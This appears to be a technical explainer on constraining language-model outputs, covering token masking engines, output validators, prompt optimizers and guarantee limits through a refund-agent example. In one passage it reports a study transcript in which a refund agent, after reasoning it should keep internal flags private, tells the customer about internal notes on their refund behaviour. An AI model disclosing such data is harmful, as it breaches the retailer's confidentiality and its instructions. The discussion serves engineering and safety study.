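# Grammar-constrained decoding, output validators and optimizer-time constraints compared

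## Three places to impose a rule on a language model

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Products built on language models, such as customer-service agents, coding tools and data-entry systems, have to follow rules. For example, an answer must be valid JSON (a standard text format for data, with named fields), or it must not expose anyone's private details or promise money the company does not owe. Writing the rule into the model's instructions helps, but any given answer may still break it. Developers therefore add other mechanisms, which can act at three points. Grammar-constrained decoding works while the model is producing text and removes every continuation that would break a formal rule. Output validators inspect the text after the model has produced it. Optimizer-time constraints steer an automated search for better instructions, which finishes before the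 product is released.

The guarantees a developer can make differ a lot between these methods, and much of the difference comes from how a language model generates text.

### How a language model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, called the next-token distribution. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

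Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, write one turn of the loop in two lines:

α = LLM(Sₜ, θ)
sₜ₊₁ ~ Categorical(α)

Here Sₜ is the text so far, t tokens long, θ is the model's trained parameters, and α is a list with one probability per token. The second line picks a token at random from that list, weighted by probability, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts the weights before the draw. Low values favour the most likely tokens, while high values make the probabilities more even. The model can instead always take the most likely token, but Barolo notes that the text then becomes repetitive.

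An instruction can make a forbidden answer rare but not impossible, because a language model's output is sampled. The same question can get different answers on different runs, and a token with a tiny probability will occasionally come up. There are a great many such tokens, and Barolo points out that software that samples without any adjustment picks one of them often enough to make the text incoherent.

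Instructions reach the model in the prompt, which is all the text it receives before it starts generating. In a finished product, much of the prompt is a system prompt, a fixed block of instructions that the developer writes and the application sends with the user's input. The system prompt affects the answer only by shifting the next-token distribution. For this reason, *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) classes prompting as control before decoding. It adds that small changes in wording or order can produce qualitatively different responses.

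### Before, during and after generation

The earliest of the three interventions happens before deployment. A prompt optimizer rewrites a system prompt or the examples in it, runs the model on test tasks with each version, and keeps the versions that score best. An optimizer-time constraint is a rule that the optimizer uses to score, filter or reject candidate prompts. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the developer set a separate limit for each requirement, such as how often an agent asks for a human colleague, and gives more weight to the limits that the current candidates exceed. The developer needs test tasks and a way to score the results, but not access to the model's internals, so the method also works on models that a provider offers only over the internet. The search produces a new system prompt but does not keep running after deployment to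 check the answers that customers get.

Token masking acts during generation. Before each draw, it sets the probability of every token that would break a formal rule to zero. Willard and Louf, whose method underlies the software library Outlines, describe this as one extra step in the loop above, which multiplies α by a mask of ones and zeros, one entry per token, before sampling. When the rule is a formal grammar, such as that of JSON or the database language SQL, the technique is called grammar-constrained decoding. Guidance, another library, and LMQL, a query language for models, also use token masking. Masking requires access to the token probabilities at every step. Developers who run the model themselves have this access, but others depend on the provider to do the masking. With Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, for instance, the developer sends a description of the wanted fields, and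 the company's servers compile it into a grammar that constrains the output.

The last place to impose a rule is in an output validator, a program or model that inspects a finished output, or a chunk of one, and passes it, repairs it, rejects it or sends it back. Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails are toolkits for building validators. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a layer of software between the user and the model. In its moderation set-up, the software first checks the user's message for attempts at manipulation. The main model then writes a response, and another call to a language model checks it for illegal, unethical or harmful content before the user sees it. A validator needs only the finished text, so it can work with almost any model. It can also consult anything else a program can reach, such as a customer database.

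The timeline is a simplification. *Answer Engineering* (2026) adds another place, guardrails on the workflow around the model, and developers often combine methods. DSPy Assertions, for example, lets a developer use the same rule to check outputs and to guide the search for a prompt. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses judge models as a kind of validator of an agent's conduct, and generates their verdicts with grammar-constrained decoding.

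### A refund agent with four rules

The agent under examination in *trajectory-judge* handles refund requests for an online retailer, and it has eight written rules to follow. A simpler refund agent is enough to show how differently rules can behave. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order and answers with a JSON object like this one:

```
{"action": "refund",
 "order_number": "W48213",
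 "amount": 40.00,
 "message": "We have refunded your headphones."}
```

The retailer sets four rules.

- Rule A: every reply has the fields action, order number, amount and message, each of a set type.
- Rule B: the amount does not exceed what the customer paid.
- Rule C: the message reveals no other customer's data and is not abusive.
- Rule D: the agent passes no more than 10% of cases to human staff.

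A program can check Rule A character by character from the text alone, with no information about refunds. Anthropic's service enforces required fields and field types through constrained decoding.

Rule B compares two numbers, one of which is in the retailer's database and changes with every order. Even a fixed ceiling can cause trouble, because Anthropic's service does not support numeric limits such as a maximum in the grammar. Most of the company's helper libraries remove the limit before sending the request and add it to the field's description, where the model can read it. Some then check the finished answer against the original limit. A developer who writes "maximum: 500" next to a field type may not realize that different mechanisms handle the two. The mask enforces the type, while the maximum becomes a prompt instruction and, with some libraries, a validator check.

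Rule C depends on meaning. A street address in the message is a breach if it belongs to anyone but the reader, and no list of words captures abuse. Another trained model usually does this kind of check. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one such system, in which classifiers sort text into four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity, and the customer can set the severity level at which filtering starts.

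Rule D is the odd one out, because no single reply can break it. Passing a case to a human may be right every time it happens, and the agent may still do it too often. Dong and colleagues work with rules of this form. For a system prompt p, they define the cost of constraint i as an average over a workload of cases, and require that average to stay within a threshold:

Cᵢ(p) = E[cᵢ(p, x)] ≤ τᵢ

For the refund agent, cᵢ is 1 when the agent hands case x to a person and 0 otherwise, and τᵢ is 0.10. The paper's own tests on retail tasks limit requests for a human agent to 15% with GPT-5-mini and 5% with GPT-5.1, both OpenAI models.

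### What a guarantee can mean

A hard guarantee holds for every released output. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) gives such a guarantee for rules that a simple pattern-matching machine can check. The method estimates how likely each partial text is to end in a valid one. The guarantee holds even if those estimates are poor, because at the final step any token that would leave the text outside the permitted set has probability zero.

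A hard guarantee covers only the text a system returns and does not ensure that it returns any. The proof assumes that at least one token keeps a positive probability at each step; otherwise there is no token to draw and the system returns nothing. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) further limits the guarantee of constrained decoding to complete outputs, a correctly implemented backend and the constraints that the grammar encodes. The guarantee therefore does not cover a reply that hits the length limit halfway through a JSON object.

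A statistical guarantee bounds how often a rule is broken, with a stated confidence and for a stated kind of input. Suppose a developer draws 300 cases at random from the retailer's traffic, and the agent's messages comply with Rule C in all of them. An agent that broke the rule in 1% of cases would comply in all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule in less than 1% of cases for traffic of that kind. The guarantee would not cover fraudsters who turn up next month with messages unlike any in the sample.

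An average from a test is weaker than this until somebody works out such a bound. If the agent escalates one case in a test of 20, its measured rate is 5%, comfortably within Rule D. But an agent with a true rate of 15% would, by chance, escalate at most one case in about 18% of such tests. Dong and colleagues state that a prompt that meets every threshold on their evaluation set has passed an empirical test, and they do not present this as a finite-sample guarantee about the wider population of cases.

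Validators that rely on judgement are hard to categorise. A classifier for Rule C can check every message, and the system can hold back every message it flags. This guarantees that every released message passed the classifier, but how often those messages are free of other people's data depends on the classifier's accuracy.

To support a hard guarantee, a validator must also fail closed, meaning that the system releases nothing when a check finds a violation or crashes. A fail-open system releases the output anyway. MITRE lists failing open in its public catalogue of software weaknesses and traces it to a wish to "fail functional", that is, to keep the product running with little administrative effort. If the content filter in Microsoft's live Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered, with the status code for success. An error message inside the response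 records that the filter did not run, and Microsoft advises developers to look for it. The refund agent faces the same choice over Rule B when the database is unreachable. Either customers wait, or refunds go out with no check on the amount.

### The rule its author wrote and the rule its author meant

All of these guarantees, hard or statistical, apply to the rule as written. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) distinguish the outputs a constraint permits from those people want. They call a constraint incomplete if it rejects some outputs that people want, and unsound if it permits some that they do not. They study program code, but the refund agent's rules fail in both ways.

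Rule B is unsound on its own because it can allow a refund that the store's policy forbids. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reports a retail test in which a customer returns a tablet that cost $989.70 and asks for the refund on a Mastercard. The agent agrees, and Rule B would allow the refund because the amount is exactly what the customer paid. But the customer had paid by gift card, and the store's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. *LedgerAgent*'s policy layer intercepted the refund because it had a rule about payment methods.

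Rule C has a similar gap because it forbids only other customers' data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) contains a transcript in which a refund agent reasons that it should mention a specialised review without revealing the internal flags on the customer's profile. It then tells the customer that the profile shows internal notes with concerns about past refund behaviour. The retailer is unlikely to want that message sent, but Rule C doesn't forbid it because the notes are about the customer who receives it.

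An agent that never hands over a case satisfies Rule D, but it may do so by paying ineligible people. The rule can also be too strict. If the retailer wants every ineligible request to go to a person, as the policy in *trajectory-judge* requires, and 12% of this week's requests are ineligible, correct behaviour breaks Rule D. Even Rule A can exclude the right answer. The order number in the *LedgerAgent* case begins with a W, so a schema that requires an integer would reject it.

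Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, have the same problem. Amster (2026), in *claimcheck*, observes that such a proof doesn't show whether the specification captures what its author meant. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications in the proof language Lean, found slips as small as missing parentheses that changed how a condition parsed. It also found a task that asked for dates as mm-dd-yyyy without settling whether a single-digit month counts. To look for mismatches, Amster's tool has one model translate the formal rule back into English without seeing the original requirement, then has a second model compare the translation with that requirement. *SWE-Proof* (2026) instead runs tests that try to falsify the specification. Either approach can expose a bad rule before a developer deploys it, but *SWE-Proof*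 states that no guarantee can establish that a specification matches an intention that exists only in ordinary language.

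## How token masking works

Token masking adds a few operations to the generation of each token, most of them simple arithmetic. The difficult one is working out which tokens the rule still allows, because the vocabulary is large and the allowed set changes with each new token.

### One turn of the loop

This example uses invented probabilities to illustrate the standard steps. Suppose the refund agent is about to generate the first token of a reply, under a mask that enforces Rule A (the four fields and their types). The model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60, an opening brace 0.15 and the two-character token `{"` 0.05. It spreads the remaining 0.20 over other tokens that cannot begin a JSON object.

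1. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
2. A grammar engine, the software that keeps track of the rule, builds the mask. It gives `{` and `{"` a one and every other token a zero.
3. Multiplying the probabilities by the mask sets the forbidden tokens to zero, so "Sure" drops from 0.60 to nothing.
4. The two surviving probabilities add up to only 0.20. Dividing both by 0.20 brings the total back to 1, with `{` at 0.75 and `{"` at 0.25.
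5. The software draws a token from these two.
6. The engine moves its position in the grammar past the new token, and the loop starts again.

If pᵢ is the probability of token i and mᵢ its entry in the mask, steps 3 and 4 amount to

p′ᵢ = mᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼpⱼ

*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent operation, which adds minus infinity to each forbidden token's score before softmax. Softmax takes exponentials, and e to the power of minus infinity is zero, so it zeroes the forbidden tokens' probabilities and renormalizes the rest at once. Within a single step the allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities (`{` is still three times as likely as `{"`), but over a whole reply the ratios between valid outputs can shift, which is called distribution distortion.

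Step 2 needs an exact definition of "allowed". Yongmin Li, Yihong Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, give this one:

c(x) = { v ∈ V : xvy ∈ L for some y ∈ Σ* }

Here x is the text so far, V is the vocabulary, L is the set of all valid complete outputs, and Σ* is the set of all possible strings. A token v belongs in the set if adding v and then some continuation y, which may be empty, would turn x into a valid output. Text has prefix feasibility if some continuation would make it a valid output. An exact mask preserves this property at every step, so a valid ending always exists, although the text may hit the length limit before reaching one.

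An engine could avoid building the whole mask by drawing a token, checking only that one, and drawing again if it fails. *Making Structured Outputs Go Brrr*, the documentation of Microsoft Research's LLGuidance engine, explains that in the worst case the software tries every token in the vocabulary, and the GPU cannot start on the next token until it finishes. A full mask does not depend on the model's scores, so the CPU can build it while the GPU computes them. If the mask is ready in time, it adds almost no delay. The CPU has between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds per token to build it, depending on the speed of the model, the number of CPU cores and the number of requests the server handles at once. Running a parser separately on each of 128,000 tokens within one millisecond would leave less than 8 nanoseconds for each.

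### Outlines: from a pattern to a lookup table

Outlines does the scan in advance. It starts with a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. Willard and Louf illustrate the method with a pattern for decimal numbers, `([0-9]*)?\.?[0-9]*`. Here `[0-9]*` stands for any number of digits, including none, and `\.?` stands for an optional decimal point. Outlines converts the pattern into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads characters. The text may end in some of these states, called accepting states.

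A machine with four states can read this pattern. It starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 when it reads a digit, state 2 when it reads a decimal point, and state 3 when it reads a digit after the point. Willard and Louf use a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1".

| State | Text so far | Allowed tokens, and the state each leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | "." → 2, "42" → 1, ".2" → 3, "1" → 1 |
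| 1 | digits only | "." → 2, "42" → 1, ".2" → 3, "1" → 1 |
| 2 | ends in the decimal point | "42" → 3, "1" → 3 |
| 3 | digits after the point | "42" → 3, "1" → 3 |

At the start, the mask removes only "A". If the model generates ".2", the machine reads two characters, passes through state 2 and stops in state 3. The pattern allows only one decimal point, so the mask now also removes "." and ".2", leaving "42" and "1". If the model generates "1" instead, the machine stops in state 1, where the same four tokens are allowed as at the start.

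The table is a small version of the index that makes Outlines fast. The software builds the index once, before generation starts. For each state and token, it runs the machine from that state through the token's characters. If the machine gets through all of them, the token goes on that state's list. During generation, the software only has to track the current state and look up its list, which takes about the same time on average however large the vocabulary is. The memory the index uses grows with the number of states.

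A working index also needs the end-of-sequence token, which the engine allows only in accepting states. Every part of this pattern is optional, so all four states are accepting. A model under this mask could therefore output only a decimal point, or nothing, and still match the pattern.

Some machines contain states from which no accepting state is reachable. Luan and colleagues call these dead states and allow a token only if it leads to a live state, which for a finite-state machine is the same as requiring prefix feasibility. The machines can get large even for everyday formats. Their machine for all valid email addresses had 43 states, and their machine for web colour codes had 1,309.

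Willard and Louf tried the method on GPT-2 medium, a small early model. When they asked for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth, the unmasked model produced a passage about a Professor Chomsky born near Paris in about 1895. With a pattern that allowed only "19" followed by two digits, it answered 1952, but the correct year is 1928. They also timed Outlines against the 2023 version of the Guidance library, which at each step looped over all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary and matched the pattern again from the start of the text. They found that the two scaled very differently as outputs got longer, although they took only one timing at each length. Guidance has since replaced that engine.

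### Nested structures need a stack

Rule A describes a flat object with four fields in one pair of braces, which a regular expression can match. Suppose the retailer adds a field for the items in an order, and an item can be a bundle that contains other items, including other bundles. The reply can then nest braces and brackets to any depth, and each must close in the reverse of the order in which it opened. A finite-state machine cannot check this at every depth, because its only memory is its current state, and a fixed number of states can represent only a limited depth of nesting.

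A pushdown automaton is a state machine with a stack, a list where it can add or remove items only at the top. To check JSON, it puts each opening brace or bracket on the stack. When a closing one arrives, it removes the top item if the two match. After `{"a":1` the top item is a brace, so `}` can follow but `]` cannot. The rules that such a machine checks form a context-free grammar, in which a symbol's definition may refer back to the symbol itself. For example, a JSON value may be an object, which can itself contain values.

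A simple lookup table cannot cover every case because token validity depends on the stack, which can be any height. For example, the token `}]` is valid only if there is a brace on top of the stack and a bracket beneath it. XGrammar, an open-source engine, solves most of this problem by sorting tokens in advance. Linzhang Li, Yixin Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *XGrammar-2* that many tokens are always valid or always invalid at a given position in the grammar, whatever lies deeper in the stack. XGrammar stores those results and checks the few remaining tokens against the actual stack during generation.

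Parser stack classification, a method by Yongmin Li and colleagues, removes the checks during generation as well. They prove that, for any given token, a finite-state machine can read the parser's stack and determine whether the token is valid. The method builds one such machine for each token and merges them into a single machine. At each step, the merged machine reads the stack once and returns a precomputed mask for the whole vocabulary. A larger vocabulary requires more computation in advance but does not slow down generation.

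### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

A grammar defines the order in which symbols such as names, numbers and punctuation marks can appear. Software that reads program code normally uses a lexer to group characters into symbols, and then a parser to check their order against the grammar. The model's tokens divide the text differently, because they come from the statistics of its training text and not from a grammar.

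In an example from LLGuidance's developers, Meta's Llama tokenizer splits a short JSON object into tokens that include `":"`. This token contains all or part of three grammar symbols: the quotation mark that ends a field name, the colon, and the quotation mark that begins a text value. In the refund agent's reply, the token is valid after `"action` because the action is text. After `"amount`, the mask has to remove it because the amount is a number, even though the token's first two characters are what the grammar requires there. The shorter token `":` is still valid.

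An engine would be simpler if it allowed only tokens that fit within one symbol. It would then remove `":"` after `"action` too, and the model would have to write the same characters as three separate tokens. The text would still be valid, but models learn almost entirely from text split into tokens in the standard way, so the model would be continuing from a sequence unlike most of its training data.

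It can also be unclear whether a symbol has ended. Willard and Louf use the Python function definition `def foo(): pass` as an example and suppose the model has written "def f" so far. An ordinary lexer would report the keyword "def" and a complete name, "f". But the name may continue, so the engine has to allow for both possibilities. The token "oo(" is valid because it finishes the name and opens the parameter list, while "):" is invalid because it would close a list that was never opened. Even the keyword is uncertain at first, since "de" could become "def" or a name such as "default".

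Yongmin Li and colleagues describe how shortcuts in some engines can cause masking errors. Syncode looks at only the first two grammar symbols in each token, which saves work during generation but lets some invalid tokens through. Li and colleagues' own method borrows a lexer that assumes every character lies within a single token. Some tokenizers split a character across several tokens, so the lexer can misread valid text and reject it.

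### Rule A under the mask

With these parts, an engine can apply Rule A throughout a reply. The table below assumes that the fields come in a fixed order, as they do when llguidance translates a JSON description into a grammar, and that the developer has ruled out extra fields. It leaves out white space, which JSON allows between symbols.

| Text so far | Example of an allowed token | Example of a forbidden token |
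|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{"` | `Sure` |
| `{"action` | `":"` | `_type` |
| `… "amount` | `":` | `":"` |
| `… "amount":` | `40` | `$` |
| `… "amount":40.` | `00` | `,` |
| `… "message":"We have` | ` refunded` | a raw line break |
| `… your headphones."` | `}` | `,` |
| `… your headphones."}` | end of sequence | any other token |

The mask blocks the token `_type` because it would produce a field called "action_type", which Rule A does not include. It blocks a dollar sign at the start of the price because a JSON number can begin only with a digit or a minus sign. It blocks a comma after "40." because the number format requires at least one digit after the point. Once the message is complete, all four fields are present, so the object must close.

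The mask removes very few tokens inside the message itself, because a JSON string can contain any character, though a few, such as quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks, must be escaped. All the text that Rule C governs is in this field, and the mask would allow another customer's address as readily as the sentence about headphones.

The model gets no information about the rule from the mask. If the prompt doesn't mention the four fields, the model's probabilities reflect some other kind of reply, and the engine keeps only the pieces that fit the rule. The documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running models on servers, therefore recommends also describing the JSON format and how to fill in the fields in the prompt, which it says can notably improve results.

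### LMQL: masks from high-level constraints

Grammars are awkward to write by hand, and many rules are easier to state in terms of words and sentences. LMQL, which Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022) introduced in *Prompting Is Programming*, lets a developer do that. A query mixes fixed text with gaps for the model to fill, and a "where" clause, borrowed from SQL, constrains the gaps. The core of a query for the refund agent might look like this:

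```
"Customer's request: {REQUEST}\n"
"Action: [ACTION]\n"
"Message: [MESSAGE]"
where
    ACTION in ["refund", "refuse", "escalate"]
    and len(words(MESSAGE)) < 40
```

In an LMQL prompt, curly brackets insert a known value and square brackets mark a gap for the model to fill. LMQL computes the token masks by evaluating the "where" clause on unfinished text in two ways, so the developer doesn't need to know anything about tokens.

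The first, final semantics, labels each part of the clause by how its current value can change: it is fixed, can only increase, can only decrease, or may change in any way. For example, the number of words in an unfinished message can only increase. After 12 words, the condition "fewer than 40" is true but could become false. At 40 words it is false and will stay false, so LMQL can abandon the attempt without waiting for the model to finish.

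This catches a violation early, but only after the model has produced it. Follow semantics evaluates the clause one token ahead. For each token that might come next, LMQL estimates the clause's resulting value, and the mask removes every token that would make the clause permanently false. Suppose the action so far is "ref". The text can still become "refund" or "refuse", so the mask keeps "und" and "use". It also keeps shorter pieces such as "u", because the model may spell the same ending with different tokens.

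Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prove that this procedure never removes a token that could still lead to a valid answer, but not that every token it keeps could. In the notation above, the LMQL mask always contains c(x) but may also contain other tokens, some of which cannot lead to a valid answer. When a constraint allows such tokens, LMQL has to backtrack, undoing some of the text and trying another route. If no allowed token is left, it stops without an answer.

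The 2022 paper reports that LMQL cut cost and latency by 26 to 80% (its abstract gives 26 to 85% for cost), compared with a program that generated text in chunks, checked each chunk, and called the model again with the whole prompt. In a question-answering task with Wikipedia look-ups, LMQL needed one call where the chunked program needed five, and billable tokens fell from 3,404 to 807. Much of the saving came from not resending the prompt and from stopping at the right place. Calls and tokens were counted, but the runs were not timed. The 85% comes from an arithmetic problem that the model, GPT-J, got wrong, although its answer was a whole number, as the constraint required. GPT-J and the other models in the main tests were small by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence of what masking would save now.

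### Guidance: templates and the engine beneath them

Guidance, which Microsoft released in 2023, is another way to combine fixed text with constrained gaps. Developers write its templates in Python. For the refund agent, a template would amount to something like this:

```
{"action": "<refund, refuse or escalate>",
 "order_number": "<W and five digits>",
 "amount": <number>,
 "message": "<text>"}
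```

The software supplies the braces, field names and colons, and the model fills only the slots, each under its own mask. The model never writes a field name, so it can't misspell one. Generation is also faster. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, LLGuidance's programming interface can append several tokens in one step instead of sampling them one by one.

llguidance is the redesigned core of Guidance, and other programs can use it separately. Its grammars can combine free and constrained text. In one example from the documentation, a reasoning model first writes whatever it likes between two markers. It must then produce either a JSON address or a refusal that begins with a set phrase.

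To build masks quickly, llguidance arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens that start with the same characters share a branch. The documentation gives an example vocabulary of twelve tokens: "a", "ab", "an", "and", "ant", "1", "10", "103", "108", "1e", "1e1" and "1e2". If the rule is "one or more digits", the engine tests the character "a", which does not fit, and skips all five tokens on that branch. It then accepts "1", "10", "103" and "108". When the "e" after "1" fails, the engine rejects the last three tokens together, having checked all twelve with six single-character tests.

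This works best when the rule excludes most of the vocabulary, as it does inside a number. Inside a text field such as the refund agent's message, the engine would have to walk almost the whole tree because nearly every branch stays open. llguidance therefore groups tokens beforehand, for example those of up to ten characters with no special JSON characters, so that it can handle a whole group at once. It also uses the lexer instead of the parser wherever it can, because the lexer needs much less computation. Typically only 0.1 to 1% of tokens need the parser.

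### Which engines are in use

Few developers choose an engine, because the program or company that runs the model usually supplies one. In August 2024 OpenAI began offering constrained decoding for JSON formats that customers define, and by May 2025 it had switched to LLGuidance, according to LLGuidance's developers. They also list the Chromium browser project and llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, among the users. Anthropic offers constrained decoding on 17 Claude models, for JSON answers and for the inputs a model passes to tools. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Structured outputs on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock service compiles a grammar the first time it receives a new JSON format and keeps it for 24 hours.

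Among the open-source serving programs, vLLM by default chooses an engine to suit each request, with XGrammar and llguidance as its main options, while SGLang recommends XGrammar. An older version of SGLang's documentation lists Outlines as the default, but a later version lists XGrammar, with Outlines and llguidance as alternatives. Outlines now uses its own engine only for regular expressions and JSON formats, and llguidance for context-free grammars, according to its *Structured Generation Backends*.

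### What a mask costs

LLGuidance's developers report an average of about 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) per mask on a demanding set of JSON formats, much less time than the model takes to compute its scores. They report that other libraries are 10 to 1,000 times slower, but note that a few very difficult cases account for some of the difference.

Yongmin Li and colleagues compared several engines on one processor thread. With the 128,256-token vocabulary of Llama 3, the average time per mask, in microseconds, was:

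| Engine | JSON formats | Java code |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 26,258 | 309,514 |
| llguidance | 73 | 1,352 |
| Parser stack classification | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Parser stack classification is fast, but it requires long preparation. For Llama 3's vocabulary, preparation took about 28 seconds and 3 gigabytes of memory per JSON format, and 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes for SQL. Users need to do it only once for each combination of grammar and vocabulary, and can then share the result. A 28-second wait would hardly matter to a retailer with one fixed format, but it would matter to a service that receives new formats from its customers all day.

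An agent with many tools is closer to the second case. Each tool has its own input format, and different requests may offer the model different tools. Linzhang Li and colleagues simulated this with 100 requests, each of which drew 10, 100 or 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No request had the same complete grammar as an earlier one, so storing whole grammars did not help. But the engine could reuse many of the grammars' parts, 80% with 100 tools per request and 96% with 500. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for the parts. It also builds many masks only when the model reaches the relevant position. It can leave the text unconstrained until the model writes a tag that names a tool, then switch to that tool's grammar.

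Putting work off this way shortens the wait before the first token but slows later ones. In the same paper's tests on about 11,000 JSON formats, an engine that prepared everything in advance took 4,960 milliseconds to start and 46 microseconds per mask. Building masks on demand cut the start to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask to 722 microseconds. With stored parts and a more compact treatment of repeated elements, the figures were 5 milliseconds and 126 microseconds. In complete runs with four models of up to 8 billion parameters, XGrammar-2 stayed within 6% of unconstrained speed.

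The two papers give conflicting results for llguidance and XGrammar. Yongmin Li and colleagues measured 73 microseconds for llguidance and 26 milliseconds for XGrammar on JSON. Linzhang Li and colleagues measured about 250 microseconds for llguidance in one tool-call format and over 1,000 in another. They also report that the original XGrammar performs well per token but takes more than a second to compile. Different tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since Yongmin Li's team tested fixed grammars and Linzhang Li's tested tool calls. Each team also found its own engine the fastest, so the rankings should be treated with some caution.

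The ranking hardly matters for the refund agent. Even 250 microseconds is near the bottom of the range that llguidance's documentation gives for the time available per token, and a mask that is ready before the model's scores adds almost no delay. The differences matter more for small models, which compute their scores quickly, and for servers that handle many requests at once. Yongmin Li and colleagues found that, in complete runs, their method's advantage over llguidance shrank with larger models and grew with larger batches of requests.

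A fast mask can still be wrong. The same team checked whether each engine accepted valid text and, for some of the JSON samples, rejected invalid text. Most engines handled over 99% of samples correctly, but Formatron rejected about a third of the SQL samples because it did not accept a common way of renaming columns, and llguidance stopped with an error on the grammar for the programming language Go. When Linzhang Li and colleagues used llguidance within SGLang for tool calls, one small model returned empty outputs and another drifted from English into other languages.

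## What token masking guarantees, and which rules it cannot express

If an engine encodes a rule correctly, token masking guarantees that every output the model finishes with an end-of-sequence token obeys the rule. The guarantee does not cover outputs cut off by a length limit.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that generation under a token mask can't get stuck and that any output that ends normally is valid. An empty text has prefix feasibility, meaning it can be extended to a valid output, as long as the rule permits any output at all. The mask preserves this property with every token. Since vocabularies include all the common single characters, the model can always write the next character of a valid continuation. The mask allows the end-of-sequence token only after a valid complete output.

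The proof does not depend on the model's probabilities, so it holds for a weak model and for a strong one that a customer has prompted to misbehave. The refund agent cannot finish a reply that has a word where the amount should be, whatever a fraudster types. But it can still refund the wrong amount or fail to finish a reply.

### Running out of tokens

A valid ending may need more tokens than the model has left. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a toy language. A valid output is a balanced set of parentheses followed by an x, and the limit is three tokens. After the model writes "(", an ordinary mask allows a second "(" because "(())x" is valid. But the text would then need three more tokens, and only one would be left. The paper's decoder, SWYB, removes the second "(" and allows only ")", which leads to "()x".

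To do this, SWYB needs an estimate of how many tokens it takes to finish from any point. It computes most of these estimates before generation:

1. It translates the grammar into a pushdown automaton, the state machine with a stack that engines use for nested structures.
2. It gives each grammar symbol a cost, which is the smallest number of tokens that can spell it. If a symbol can take many forms, as a number can, SWYB uses the shortest.
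3. For each combination of state and stack, up to a maximum stack height H, it finds the cheapest route to an accepting state. The total cost of that route is the distance, d_H.

With K tokens left, SWYB keeps a token only if the distance after adding it is at most K − 1. The candidates are the model's most likely tokens and some from the automaton. SWYB also uses beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the best.

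Collura and colleagues prove that every output SWYB returns is valid, and that SWYB returns an output if the distance from the starting point is no more than the token limit T. The second guarantee holds because the distance always comes with a known route to the end. The automaton proposes the first token of that route at every step, so at least one partial text can always finish in time.

The condition d_H ≤ T can fail even when a short valid output exists, because the distance may be an overestimate and covers only stacks up to height H. SWYB then reports that it cannot certify completion, and does not return invalid output. The condition is easy to meet for Rule A because a reply with an empty message takes at most a few dozen tokens.

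The theorem does not guarantee that the message itself is complete. As the limit approaches, a decoder of this kind has to close the message even if it is mid-sentence, so a customer could receive "We have refunded your" inside valid JSON. A parser would catch a reply that an ordinary mask left unfinished, but it will not catch this one because the JSON is valid.

The team tested SWYB on 100 JSON tasks with a limit of 120 tokens. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched the required format.

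| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 57 | 49 | 87 |
| Guidance | 89 | 84 | 87 |
| Outlines | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| XGrammar | 85 | 88 | 85 |
| SWYB | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On 1,034 database questions, all of SWYB's SQL queries were valid, and 52% to 63% returned the right result, compared with 46% to 61% without a mask. On 6,185 drone-planning tasks, the models wrote formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Every formula written with the mask was valid, but only 22% to 32% had the right meaning, compared with 10% to 31% without a mask.

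SWYB takes 6 to 13 seconds per SQL query, compared with less than one second for the unmasked models. Preparing the SQL grammar for up to three nested queries took 3 hours and 40 minutes, but this is done only once. Beam search is also essential. Without it, SWYB's accuracy on SQL with the smallest model was 26%, compared with 46% for the same model with no constraint.

Collura and colleagues also raised the token limit for the other JSON methods to as much as 4,096, and the share of correct formats hardly changed. They conclude that ordinary masks let the model keep opening nested structures with no signal to close them. This can't be the whole explanation, because with Qwen2.5 7B and a limit of 512 tokens, every reply under Outlines parsed as JSON, yet 7% broke the required format. A reply that parses is almost certainly complete, so the proof should cover it. These failures more likely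 occurred because the mask enforced looser rules than the format required.

### Rules that the engine leaves out

Developers usually describe the format they want in JSON Schema, a standard language with keywords for required fields, types, text patterns, list lengths and more. An engine has to translate each schema into a grammar, and no engine supports every keyword. Anthropic, for example, removes numeric limits.

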